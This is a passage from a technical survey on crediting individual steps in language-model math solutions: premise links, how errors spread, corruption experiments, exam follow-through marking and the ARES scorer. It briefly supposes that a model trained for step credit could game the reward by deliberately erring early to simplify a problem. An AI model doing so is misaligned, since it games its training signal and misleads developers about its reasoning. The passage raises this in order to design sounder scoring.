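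To test both, they built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and the researchers sampled about 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each collection. They also had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. PERL contains 607 solutions with about six steps each. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors, finding 764 native mistakes and 741 inherited ones. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in four and the error labels in five.

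The next table gives the results for listing all premises at once. Precision is the percentage of the model's links that are also in the reference labels, and recall is the percentage of the reference links that the model found.

| Model | Precision, grade-school problems | Recall, grade-school problems | Precision, competition problems | Recall, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
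| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1 | 95.4 | 72.6 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 86.2 | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

These models all date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. The larger models missed few links but named many extra ones, especially on harder problems. If GPT-4o finds each link with a probability of 0.944 and its misses are independent, it finds all four links in the pens graph 79 percent of the time. That is much higher than the 18 percent estimated from the annotation of long reasoning with 14 kinds of relation. But PERL's solutions are short, and its reference labels come from another model. The prompt also let models name the question as a premise, which may have raised the scores because those links are easy to find.

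Asking about pairs of sentences mostly made the results worse. On grade-school solutions with correct answers, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7 to 99.0 percent but lowered its precision from 89.4 to 75.3 percent. GPT-4o tended to include indirect premises, such as listing S1 as a premise of S3 when S1 supports S3 only through another sentence. GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 84.8 to 82.8 percent, and its precision hardly changed.

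### What the links add

Mukherjee and colleagues then used the links to find mistakes. In the baseline, the model reads the whole solution so far and labels the latest step as correct, a native mistake or an inherited one. With the links, the model checks the step's calculation and whether the step follows from its premises. A program then marks a valid step as an inherited mistake if any of its premises is wrong. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong answers.

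| Model and method | Correct steps | Native mistakes | Inherited mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its own links | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reference links | 90.2 | 75.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, its own links | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, reference links | 96.8 | 60.0 | 41.8 |

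The large gain on inherited mistakes arises partly because the model no longer has to recognise that a step is both valid and built on a mistake. The program works that out from the graph, but only if the model has caught the original mistake. If the model misses the mistake in S1, then S2, S3 and S5 will also be labelled correct.

The reference links barely helped the models find inherited mistakes, so the judgments of individual steps seem to limit the method more than the links do, at least on short problems. Both models found slightly more inherited mistakes with their own links than with the reference links, but they also mislabelled more correct steps. Extra links among the models' own would explain both results, since they give a step more ways to inherit an error.

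The loss of accuracy was larger on harder problems. On competition solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2 percent with the whole solution to 77.9 percent with the links it had identified itself. GPT-4o's fell from 98.6 to 91.8 percent. For a scorer used mostly on correct solutions, the added false alarms could outweigh the gain.

All the models did better on mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted than on real ones. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with links was 86.2 percent on solutions with inserted mistakes and 74.5 percent on real failures. This is probably because an inserted mistake conflicts with the otherwise sound solution around it, while a model that misunderstands a problem can make several mistakes that are consistent with one another. Solutions with inserted mistakes may also contain more correct steps, which raises the average for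 a judge that tends to call steps correct. Tests that use only inserted mistakes therefore make error detection look easier than it is.

### When either premise is enough

A plain graph can't show whether a step's premises are linked (all needed) or convergent (each giving separate support). Suppose a solver who has multiplied correctly works out the shop's income in two ways:

- A: The shop had 76 pens to sell at 2 dollars each.
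- B: All 96 pens would have brought in 192 dollars, but the broken ones cost the shop 40.
- C: So the shop earned 152 dollars.

Either A or B is enough for C, while S5 needs both S3 and S4, but the graphs A → C ← B and S3 → S5 ← S4 have the same shape.

A hypergraph solves this by letting a single arrow start from several steps. S5 gets one arrow from the set {S3, S4}. C gets two arrows, one from {A} and one from {B}. A valid step is sound if every step in at least one of its premise sets is sound. Park keeps the same information in records. All the premises within a record are needed, and separate records for the same conclusion are alternatives.

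A hypergraph helps only if it keeps more than one premise set for a step. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a hypergraph because later sentences often rest on several earlier ones jointly. Liu and colleagues also use a hypergraph, but they choose a single minimal premise set for each step, so their hypergraph can't record a second source of support. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines several solutions to the same problem, and when two of them support a claim with different premises, it keeps both sets. It matches claims across solutions by grouping sentences with similar meanings, so sentences that differ only in a number, such as "the shop has 86 pens" and "the shop has 96 pens", could end up in one group.

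Alternative premises also complicate the evaluation of extracted graphs. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that if a claim follows from either of two others, a plain graph is equally correct with a link from either one. Two annotators could therefore choose different correct links, but precision and recall against a single reference graph would count the disagreement as an error.

### What a wrong link does to the scores

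Suppose a grader correctly marks S1 as invalid and the other four sentences in the pens example as valid, then uses the graph to work out which are sound. Of the ten possible links from an earlier sentence to a later one, four belong in the graph. The table shows the effect of leaving out each correct link or adding each wrong one.

| Mistake in the graph | Steps labelled sound |
|---|---|
| None | S4 |
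| S1 → S2 missing | S2, S3, S4, S5 |
| S2 → S3 missing | S3, S4, S5 |
| S3 → S5 missing | S4, S5 |
| S4 → S5 missing | S4 |
| S1 → S4, S2 → S4 or S3 → S4 added | None |
| S1 → S3, S1 → S5 or S2 → S5 added | S4 |

Three of the four missing links make the wrong answer, 117 dollars, look sound. The damage is greatest when the missing link is next to the mistake. Three of the six wrong links lead to S4 and take away credit it deserves. The other three change nothing, because they repeat a dependence that already exists through other steps. The indirect premises that models give when asked about pairs are often harmless in this way, so precision overstates the damage they do.

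Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because an extra premise doesn't stop anyone from checking a step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prefer extra links to missing ones, because an extra link may make their filter remove a true claim, but a missing one can leave an unsupported claim in the answer. This preference is less convincing for assigning credit, since a single wrong link to S4 violates the requirement to leave independent steps alone.

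Extra links are most harmful after a repair. If the model writes "12 × 8 is 96, not 86, so 76 pens are left", an extractor may list S1 as a premise because the sentence mentions 86. The repair would then count as unsound, along with every later step that uses 76.

A missing link has the opposite effect if the grader also uses the graph to judge validity. Without the link from S3, a grader who sees only the listed premises cannot tell where the 132 in S5 comes from, and may mark S5 as a native mistake even though its subtraction is correct.

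Recording doubt about the links can soften these effects. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts a model to list only direct dependencies, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and to leave out any below 0.3. If a model links S3 to S4 with a confidence of 0.4, a scorer could treat S4 as having a 60 percent chance of being sound instead of marking it unsound. This helps only if the model is less confident about its wrong links than about its correct ones.

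### Long reasoning traces

Extracting premises is harder when a model writes hundreds of sentences. Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that GPT-4o struggled with outputs containing many claims. To keep the input short, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows the extracting model only the current line of reasoning and the ends of some other branches, so the model can't link a step to a result in the middle of an abandoned branch. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels each link with a type, such as inference or repetition, and a strength. These labels could help a grader decide which links pass on mistakes.

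Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, tested premise links on 13 long traces with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 made checkable claims. GPT-5 listed the premises of each of these 1,171 sentences, using the all-at-once method from Mukherjee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose that method for its 90 percent recall, measured on solutions of about six steps. Their system then searched the web for evidence on factual claims, used a logic program to check inferences, and passed any errors along the links.

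Averaged over the traces, the system found 80 percent of the wrong sentences, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found 66 percent, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. Some of the system's false alarms occurred because the logic program rejected steps that left even a small assumption unstated.

The links multiplied such errors, and 44 percent of the false alarms were on steps flagged only because they depended on a flagged step. In one trace, the system wrongly rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because its web search had found a similar but different claim. It then flagged a run of 18 sentences. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because their system is meant for people, who can follow the links back to the first flagged sentence and check it. Nobody makes that check in automatic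 scoring, so a correct solution could lose most of its credit because of one wrong verdict near the start.

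## How mistakes spread through chains of reasoning

A dependency graph shows which steps a mistake could affect, but not how the model will handle it. After the mistake in S1, the model may carry it forward, correct it, reach the right answer another way, or make another mistake in S2.

If the model makes another mistake, the graph can't show why. Having the wrong line S1 in its context may have made the model more likely to get S2 wrong, in which case S1 is partly responsible for the error in S2. But the model may also be bad at arithmetic and would have made both mistakes anyway. If so, the error in S2 shouldn't be attributed to S1 at all.

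### Early evidence of snowballing

Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that models got nearly all the values in the first layers of their computation graphs right, but that the share of fully correct values fell towards zero in deeper layers. Errors carried over from earlier steps (propagation errors) usually outnumbered errors made at the step itself (local errors).

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, published the same year, Muru Zhang and colleagues studied false claims that models make to support an earlier answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no immediately and then justify the answer, sometimes with a false factorization. When the researchers asked about these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own. A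 lack of knowledge therefore can't be the only cause of the false claims.

To tell whether mistakes spread, one needs to know what a chain looks like when they don't. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out such a baseline. Suppose every step is right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and the model never repairs anything. A run of n steps is then free of mistakes with probability pⁿ, and this falls to a chosen level s after about

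n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run drops to one half after 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 after 693. Mistakes in this baseline fall at random. If one mistake makes another more likely, they should come in clusters.

### Why clusters prove little

Mistakes come in clusters. In state-tracking puzzles, Guo and colleagues found that 8.9 percent of steps following a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.1 percent of steps following a correct one. They seem to have counted only new mistakes, because the 8.9 percent figure would be far higher if it included errors carried over from earlier steps.

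The figures Guo and colleagues measured could also arise because some puzzles are harder than others, even if no slip affects any other. Suppose three quarters of the puzzles are easy, with a 1 percent chance of a slip at every step, and one quarter are hard, with an 11 percent chance. About 79 percent of all slips then occur in hard puzzles, so a step that follows a slip is probably in a hard puzzle and is more likely to go wrong. The error rate is 8.9 percent after a slip and 3.3 percent after a correct step, almost exactly the rates they measured.

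In the model that Guo and colleagues fitted to their results, the error rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Two neighboring steps late in a chain are therefore each more likely to be wrong than two early ones, even if neither affects the other. Their figures show that mistakes cluster, but they aren't enough to determine why.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to control for difficulty in long factual answers. A claim in an answer counts as unsupported if a web search doesn't back it up. For four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71.

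To control for topic, Chakrabarti also computed the ratio using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and it stayed above 1. This restriction excludes subjects on which the model got everything right or everything wrong, but it removes only some of the difficulty that neighboring claims share. A model may be accurate about a scientist's discoveries but not about the scientist's childhood, and claims about the childhood tend to appear next to each other.

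The ratio's growth with model size also needs careful interpretation, because the ratio's upper limit differed between models. The smallest model made an unsupported claim 74 percent of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The largest of the four did so 29 percent of the time, so its ratio could have been higher. The effect still grew when measured in percentage points. An unsupported claim raised the chance of another by about 6 points for the smallest model and about 21 for the largest.

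On the same kind of question, Chakrabarti estimated that the rate of unsupported claims rose over the course of an answer from 63 percent to about 72 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11 percent to about 28 percent for one with 32 billion parameters. The larger model's rate rose more relative to its starting value (153 percent, compared with 14 percent for the smallest), but it still ended with a much lower rate.

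### Changing what the model has already written

An intervention can separate cause from shared difficulty, because the topic stays the same while the experimenter changes something else. Chakrabarti changed how the model picks its next word. For each candidate word x, a stronger model supplies a second opinion, and the disagreement is

δ(x) = log(model's probability of x) − log(stronger model's probability of x)

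Where the disagreement was large, Chakrabarti replaced the model's probabilities p(x) with new ones proportional to

p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The squared term lowers the probability of words on which the two models disagree by an unusual amount, and λ sets how strongly. The value of ν keeps the average disagreement unchanged. The best setting for each of six models cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent. When Chakrabarti intervened only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims disappeared.

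This shows that models could have avoided many of the later false claims. It doesn't show that the earlier claim caused them, because the earlier claim was still present. A stronger model influenced the later words, which could improve them even if the first false claim had no effect. Holding the average disagreement constant doesn't rule this out, because the stronger model still changes which words are likely.

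Sinha and colleagues controlled how many earlier mistakes the model saw. They gave it a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's past answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The rest of the task stayed the same, so any difference in later accuracy had to come from the mistakes in the history.

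The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore came from native mistakes, which the models would have made less often after a clean history.

Mistakes in the history also lowered the accuracy of three models with more than 200 billion parameters, although length alone was no longer a problem, since these models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model learns to continue a text in the way that fits it best, so a history full of errors makes more errors likely.

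The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which makes them write out long working before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers only partly reduced it.

Thinking models may still pass on mistakes. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and the setup also removed the working from earlier turns. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The thinking models may have avoided the mistakes in the history by ignoring it, which they could do because a sum can be redone from the start. Within a single chain of reasoning, a model usually needs its earlier results.

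Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that an error in a value the model carries forward can persist uncorrected. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a long series of records and gave a running count of them with each answer. Without interference, it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by ten. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs.

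The gap stayed at ten, so the model was counting correctly from a wrong number. This is a pure case of inheritance, with one native mistake followed by many valid but unsound steps. When Serval put the true count in front of every later message, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step. Because the reminder was repeated at every step, the experiment doesn't show whether a single correction would have been enough.

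Serval also found a cause of mistakes unrelated to earlier ones. Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and it rarely became correct again. In one set of runs, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count, but many of these errors may have carried over from a few earlier mistakes.

Mistakes can therefore cause further native mistakes, at least when ordinary models do simple sums over many turns. Some evidence suggests that this also happens in long factual answers, but whether it happens in Guo and colleagues' puzzles is still an open question.

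### Whether a wrong step changes the answer

A mistake that spreads to other steps does not necessarily make the final answer wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that a model had got right, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the pens example, they might change 12 × 8 = 96 to 12 × 8 = 86 and see whether the model still gets 137 dollars.

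The test used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from many school and college subjects (MMLU) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). The table shows how often the model's final answer was wrong, with its usual accuracy on each benchmark in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
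|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 (86.5) | 12.4 (55.3) | 5.1 (38.5) |
| MMLU | 22.3 (74.8) | 62.8 (40.8) | 2.7 (52.4) |
| BBH | 40.9 (57.9) | 65.5 (40.1) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For Gemma, a corrupted step hardly ever mattered on easy problems and often did on hard ones. But the corruptions differed as well. Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the grade-school problems, and had inserted false statements in the other two benchmarks, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They ran several further tests to find out whether the task or the kind of corruption was responsible:

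- They used the same five kinds of false statement on MMLU and BBH. Each kind led to wrong answers more often on BBH, by 13 to 24 percentage points.
- They inserted false statements into grade-school problems, where only 6.5 percent of the answers then came out wrong.
- They changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BBH. This time 64.5 percent of the answers were wrong, about 16 times the rate for the same kind of change in grade-school problems.
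- They compared 29 MMLU subjects, which share one format. The rate ran from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a subject called global facts, although the latter rests on only 54 continuations.
- They varied the size of the numerical change, from adding 1 to more than doubling the number. Within a task, this moved the rate by at most 4 points.

A statistical model of all the results overstates the importance of difficulty relative to the kind of corruption. In the model, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of corruption for 0.8 percent. But the kind of corruption matters a great deal when the task involves computing with the corrupted information. In the multistep arithmetic problems, changed numbers spoiled 64.5 percent of the answers, while false statements spoiled only 18.6 percent. The comparison among MMLU subjects is better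 evidence that difficulty matters, since the format and the kinds of corruption stayed the same.

The rate for BBH is also too high. Two people read a random sample of the continuations and found that the corruption had carried through in 24 percent of the BBH cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. Most of the gap came from word or letter answers that the program had wrongly marked as incorrect. The readers found that the corruption had carried through in 15 percent of the MMLU cases and none of the grade-school problems. The three benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

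Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. On all three benchmarks, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed corrupted steps more often. The distilled DeepSeek model was an exception on BBH, where it was the least accurate of the three but followed corrupted steps least often. Its training in long reasoning probably taught it to check its work, which fits the finding about thinking models. However, Jia and Mu selected its solutions by a stricter rule, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

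A model may also get some hard problems wrong after almost any disturbance, whatever the content of the inserted step. To check this, Jia and Mu measured the share of words introduced by the corruption that reappeared in the continuation. On BBH, the share was only 1.7 percent when the answer was wrong and 0.8 percent when it was right. On grade-school problems, where numbers are easy to trace, the shares were 38 percent and 27 percent.

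Jia and Mu tried to determine whether a model that reached the right answer had corrected the mistake or passed over it, but they couldn't. The share of these cases that a judge model labeled as silently passing over the mistake ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions they gave it. In the pens example, if the model writes 96 − 20 = 76 straight after 12 × 8 = 86, one reader will call this a repair and another will say that the model passed over the 86, though both would agree that the new step doesn't depend on the faulty one.

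### Mistakes that nothing uses

Jia and Mu inserted mistakes into the main line of a solution that had been working, but many of the mistakes models make on their own occur in places that don't matter. Lee and colleagues used their *ReasoningFlow* graphs to trace wrong steps in competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), to see whether each one led nowhere, fed into a right answer or fed into a wrong one.

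| Model | Problems | Wrong steps | Unused | Fed a right answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
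| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

For the first three models, all reasoning models, Lee and colleagues report that 79.6 percent of wrong steps went unused, 6.0 percent were used to reach a right answer and 14.4 percent were used to reach a wrong one. These are unweighted averages of the six rows, so the 61 wrong steps in one row count as much as the 3,398 in another. Pooling all the wrong steps gives 82.8, 6.0 and 11.2 percent.

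The other two models, which weren't trained for long reasoning, mostly used more of their wrong steps. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 on competition problems, where it left 90 percent of its wrong steps unused. The science questions are multiple choice, and Lee and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to reach the right option despite a faulty step.

Missing arrows don't seem to explain the high share of unused mistakes. Lee and colleagues read 30 of the unused steps and found that a missing arrow had cut off only three from the answer. Of the 30, 12 belonged to an approach the model had given up, 10 had been checked and corrected, and three rested on an assumption the model later rejected. The rest were irrelevant facts.

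The figures for the other two categories are less reliable. When GPT-5.1 drew the graphs for DeepSeek-R1's competition problems, the unused share rose only from 89.3 to 89.7 percent, but the share that fed into a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 percent, and the share that fed into a right one rose from 3.7 to 9.2 percent. There is also some doubt about which steps were wrong. Of 153 steps that the model judge had marked as errors, the researchers clearly agreed with 61 percent and partly agreed with another 19 percent.

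These counts are consistent with the finding that a corrupted step often ruins a hard problem, once we exclude the mistakes that nothing uses. Of the wrong steps in reasoning models that did feed into an answer, about two thirds fed a wrong answer and a third fed a right one. A mistake in the main line of reasoning on a hard problem often leads to a wrong answer, but most of the mistakes that reasoning models make are elsewhere.

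Corrections along the way account for part of this. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per solution and finished answers 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the old one. The new version also helped produce a correct final answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the old one.

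Corrections help on the whole, but nearly two thirds of the steps that the models corrected were already right, and 16 percent of the replacements were wrong. A scorer can't take "Wait, that should be 96" as proof that the earlier number was wrong or that the new one is right.

### Early mistakes and late ones

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that later mistakes do more harm than early ones. The usual expectation is the reverse, because more of the solution comes after an early mistake. They altered a number in one step of correct grade-school solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. The table gives the results for four-step solutions, which the model normally got right 95.8 percent of the time.

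| Altered step | Steps left | Accuracy afterwards | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 44.1% | 51.7 |

Reversing an operator, such as turning a plus into a minus, had a similar effect. In three-step solutions, it caused a drop of 17.9 points at the second step and 56.8 at the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model becomes less able to change its line of reasoning as it goes on.

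A simpler explanation is that an error in the last step leaves the model almost no chance to correct it. If someone changes S5 from a correct 152 − 15 = 137 to 152 − 15 = 127, the wrong number is already the answer. Each earlier position leaves one more step in which the model may return to the right value. In the table, each additional step cuts the loss roughly in half, as one would expect if the model had about an even chance of recovering at every step. Three positions are too few to confirm this, but their results can be explained without assuming that commitment grows.

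Jia and Mu found that corrupting earlier steps did more harm. Across their three benchmarks, the answer was wrong in 33.5 percent of cases when they corrupted a step a quarter of the way through, 27.4 percent halfway through and 22.5 percent three quarters of the way through. Even at three quarters, some of the solution usually remained to be written, so they never tested the case in which Zhang and colleagues found the largest loss.

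That can't be the whole explanation, because the third step of four is also three quarters of the way through, and Zhang and colleagues found a mistake there twice as harmful as one in the second step. The mixture of problems matters too. Most of Jia and Mu's solutions came from the two harder benchmarks, where models follow corrupted steps more often. On those problems, a model with more steps left to write may have more chances to build on the mistake, while on a grade-school problem it has more chances to recompute a simple product.

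Jia and Mu's figures give this idea some support. The overall rate of wrong answers rose from 19.7 percent with one or two steps left to 41.0 percent with nine or more, the opposite of what the grade-school experiment suggests. But when they compared only cases with three or four steps left, late mistakes no longer led to fewer wrong answers. The rates were 29.4 percent for early corruptions, 23.1 percent for middle ones and 30.6 percent for late ones. The rate for late corruptions was 4.8 percent in grade-school problems and 38.1 percent in BBH. Position explains little after accounting for the number of steps left and the difficulty of the problem.

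The results still differ widely on grade-school problems, where Gemma failed after 3.9 percent of the corruptions and Qwen after many more. The studies used different models and different edits. Most of Jia and Mu's changes to these problems swapped an operator. If a swap leaves the stated result unchanged, as when 12 × 8 = 96 becomes 12 + 8 = 96, the model can keep using the right number. Their changes to numbers led to a wrong answer more often, in 8.6 percent of cases, but that is still well below the losses that Zhang and colleagues report.

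Both experiments inserted mistakes that the model hadn't made. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made on its own in competition mathematics. More than 85 percent of failures began in the first 30 percent of the solution, and the reasoning that followed was usually coherent but wrong. Of the failed solutions, 43.5 percent contained just one faulty passage.

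Mistakes seem to come early in these figures partly because failed solutions were much longer than successful ones, as the model kept going after the mistake. A mistake at step 6 of what would have been a 20-step solution is 30 percent of the way through, but if the model continues to 40 steps, the same mistake is only 15 percent of the way through. Zhu and colleagues also counted a passage as faulty only if its mistake kept the model from the right answer, so the figures leave out early mistakes that the model repaired.

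They then went back to the last good passage before each failure and had the model try again several times. In more than 20 percent of cases, at least one attempt succeeded, so the model could solve these problems but had taken a wrong turn. In the remaining cases, every attempt failed, which suggests that the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the particular mistake.

Models also tend to be more uncertain at a first mistake than at the ones that follow. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about its next word jumped where a failure began. Chakrabarti saw a similar jump at the first unsupported claim in a series that halved within one word. A standard method for detecting false claims, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, gave scores 28 to 34 percent lower for the later claims in a series than for the first, even though the later claims were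 nearly four times as numerous. A scorer that relies on the model's uncertainty may therefore catch the first mistake and miss most of the later ones, including any that don't stem from the first.

### The pattern that credit has to match

No fixed discount for a mistake's position in the solution fits these results. The same kind of change to a number made 4 percent of answers wrong in one set of problems and 65 percent in another. A late mistake may make the answer wrong because no steps remain to correct it, but an early mistake may also do so if the problem is too hard for the model to recover. How much a mistake matters depends on what the model does next in that solution, so scoring has to be based on the solution's actual steps.

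In the long reasoning that reasoning models produce, the answer doesn't depend on most of the wrong steps, so those steps shouldn't lose points when the answer is wrong. They are still mistakes, and a developer who wants careful reasoning may give a small penalty for each one that isn't carried over from an earlier step, and add to it only if the mistake reaches the answer. An outcome reward does neither because it scores only the final answer.

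Serval's counter is the clearest case for penalizing a mistake only once, since penalizing each line would lower the model's score for counting correctly. The model should also receive credit again once it returns to the true value, even without an explicit correction.

New mistakes that an earlier mistake made more likely are harder to classify. If all the clustering in the puzzles of Guo and colleagues were causal, (8.9 − 3.1) / 8.9, or 65 percent, of the mistakes directly after a mistake would not have happened without the earlier one. For the largest model in Chakrabarti's comparison, the ratio of 1.71 gives 42 percent. Shared difficulty would lower both figures, possibly to zero for the puzzles.

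The dependency graph doesn't show when a mistake in one step makes a mistake in an independent step more likely. Suppose the mistake in S1 made the model more likely to write 3 × 5 = 18 in S4. Under the requirement to leave independent steps alone, S1 should not be penalized for the mistake in S4. That is right for grading the argument, since S4 is invalid whatever caused it. In training, a developer might want to assign S1 part of the penalty, but working out how much would require repeated runs both with S1 corrected and with it unchanged.

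## Judging each sentence against its premises

When one slip makes most of the later lines in a solution wrong, as in the pens example, many school examiners give follow-through marks for correct working from the earlier wrong result. Two methods for checking language models, ARES and coherent factuality, also judge each step against what came before it. But they are meant to identify steps a reader can rely on, so they give a low score to a correct calculation that uses a wrong number, or delete it.

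### Follow-through marks

The marking instructions in Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), for an exam near the end of secondary school, require markers to keep marking after an error. In one question, students must find the inverse of g(x) = x/5 + 6. A student might multiply y = x/5 + 6 by 5 but forget to multiply the 6, getting 5y = x + 6. If the student then solves this wrong equation correctly, the answer is wrong but earns two of the three marks.

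Suppose each step about the pens is worth one mark. S1 gets no mark and the other four steps get one each, so the solution scores 4 out of 5. The solution with four slips scores 1 out of 5. Markers also record the difference on the page. *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) from SQA (since replaced by Qualifications Scotland) tells them to underline an error, put a cross where it loses a mark, and use a combined cross and tick for follow-through marks.

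The most important exception to the rules concerns slips that make the later work easier. Markers may give follow-through marks only if the student's working is about as difficult as the expected working. In one example, a student rearranges x² + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4 but drops the square and writes x − 4x + 3 = 0, which gives x = 1. The student loses one mark for miscopying and another because the equation is no longer quadratic. A student who writes the same faulty line but then factorises the intended quadratic, getting x = 1 or 3, receives all the marks.

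This rule would apply to the pens solution if the model had added instead of multiplying and written 12 × 8 = 20. The next two steps would be 20 − 20 = 0 and 0 × 2 = 0. Both are valid, but a marker could refuse to give marks for them because they are so easy. Scottish markers award marks for skills that students demonstrate, and these steps demonstrate very little. Someone looking for the fault should still count both steps as valid. In training, the exception could be useful, because a model that earns credit for every valid step might learn to make problems easier by getting an early step wrong.

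Another exception covers questions that give the answer and ask students to show how to reach it. The last mark on these questions can't be a follow-through mark unless the instructions for the question allow it. If the question had said "Show that the shop has 137 dollars left", S5 would lose its mark and the total would be 3 out of 5.

Follow-through marking doesn't always show where the fault is. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), for an English certificate in further mathematics, separates method marks, for the right operation, from accuracy marks, for the right result. After a slip, a student can still earn every method mark but loses the accuracy mark for the final answer, unless the mark scheme allows follow-through. Suppose a scheme gives a method mark for each of the five operations about the pens and an accuracy mark for 137 dollars. The original solution gets 5 out of 6, but it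 loses the mark at the final answer instead of at S1, where the slip is. The solution with four slips also gets 5 out of 6, because it uses the same operations. If two slips cancel and the answer is still 137, the student could get full marks.

AQA's schemes also specify in advance which steps depend on others. A "dependent" method mark is available only to students who have earned an earlier one. This is practical for an exam question that thousands of students answer, but a scorer for language models has to identify the dependencies in each new solution.

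### How ARES scores a step

You and colleagues built ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) because a model that reads a whole solution may accept a late step on the strength of an earlier mistake. ARES uses an entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that a set of premises supports a claim. In their experiments, this was a language model that chose one of seven labels from "Very Likely" to "Very Unlikely", which a program converted to numbers between 1 and 0. The procedure is:

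1. Start with the facts in the question, and keep each one with a chosen probability (0.95 in the main experiments).
2. Give the entailment model the claims kept so far and the next step, and record the probability it returns.
3. Keep the step with that probability. Otherwise, discard it, so that no later step can use it.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the solution ends.
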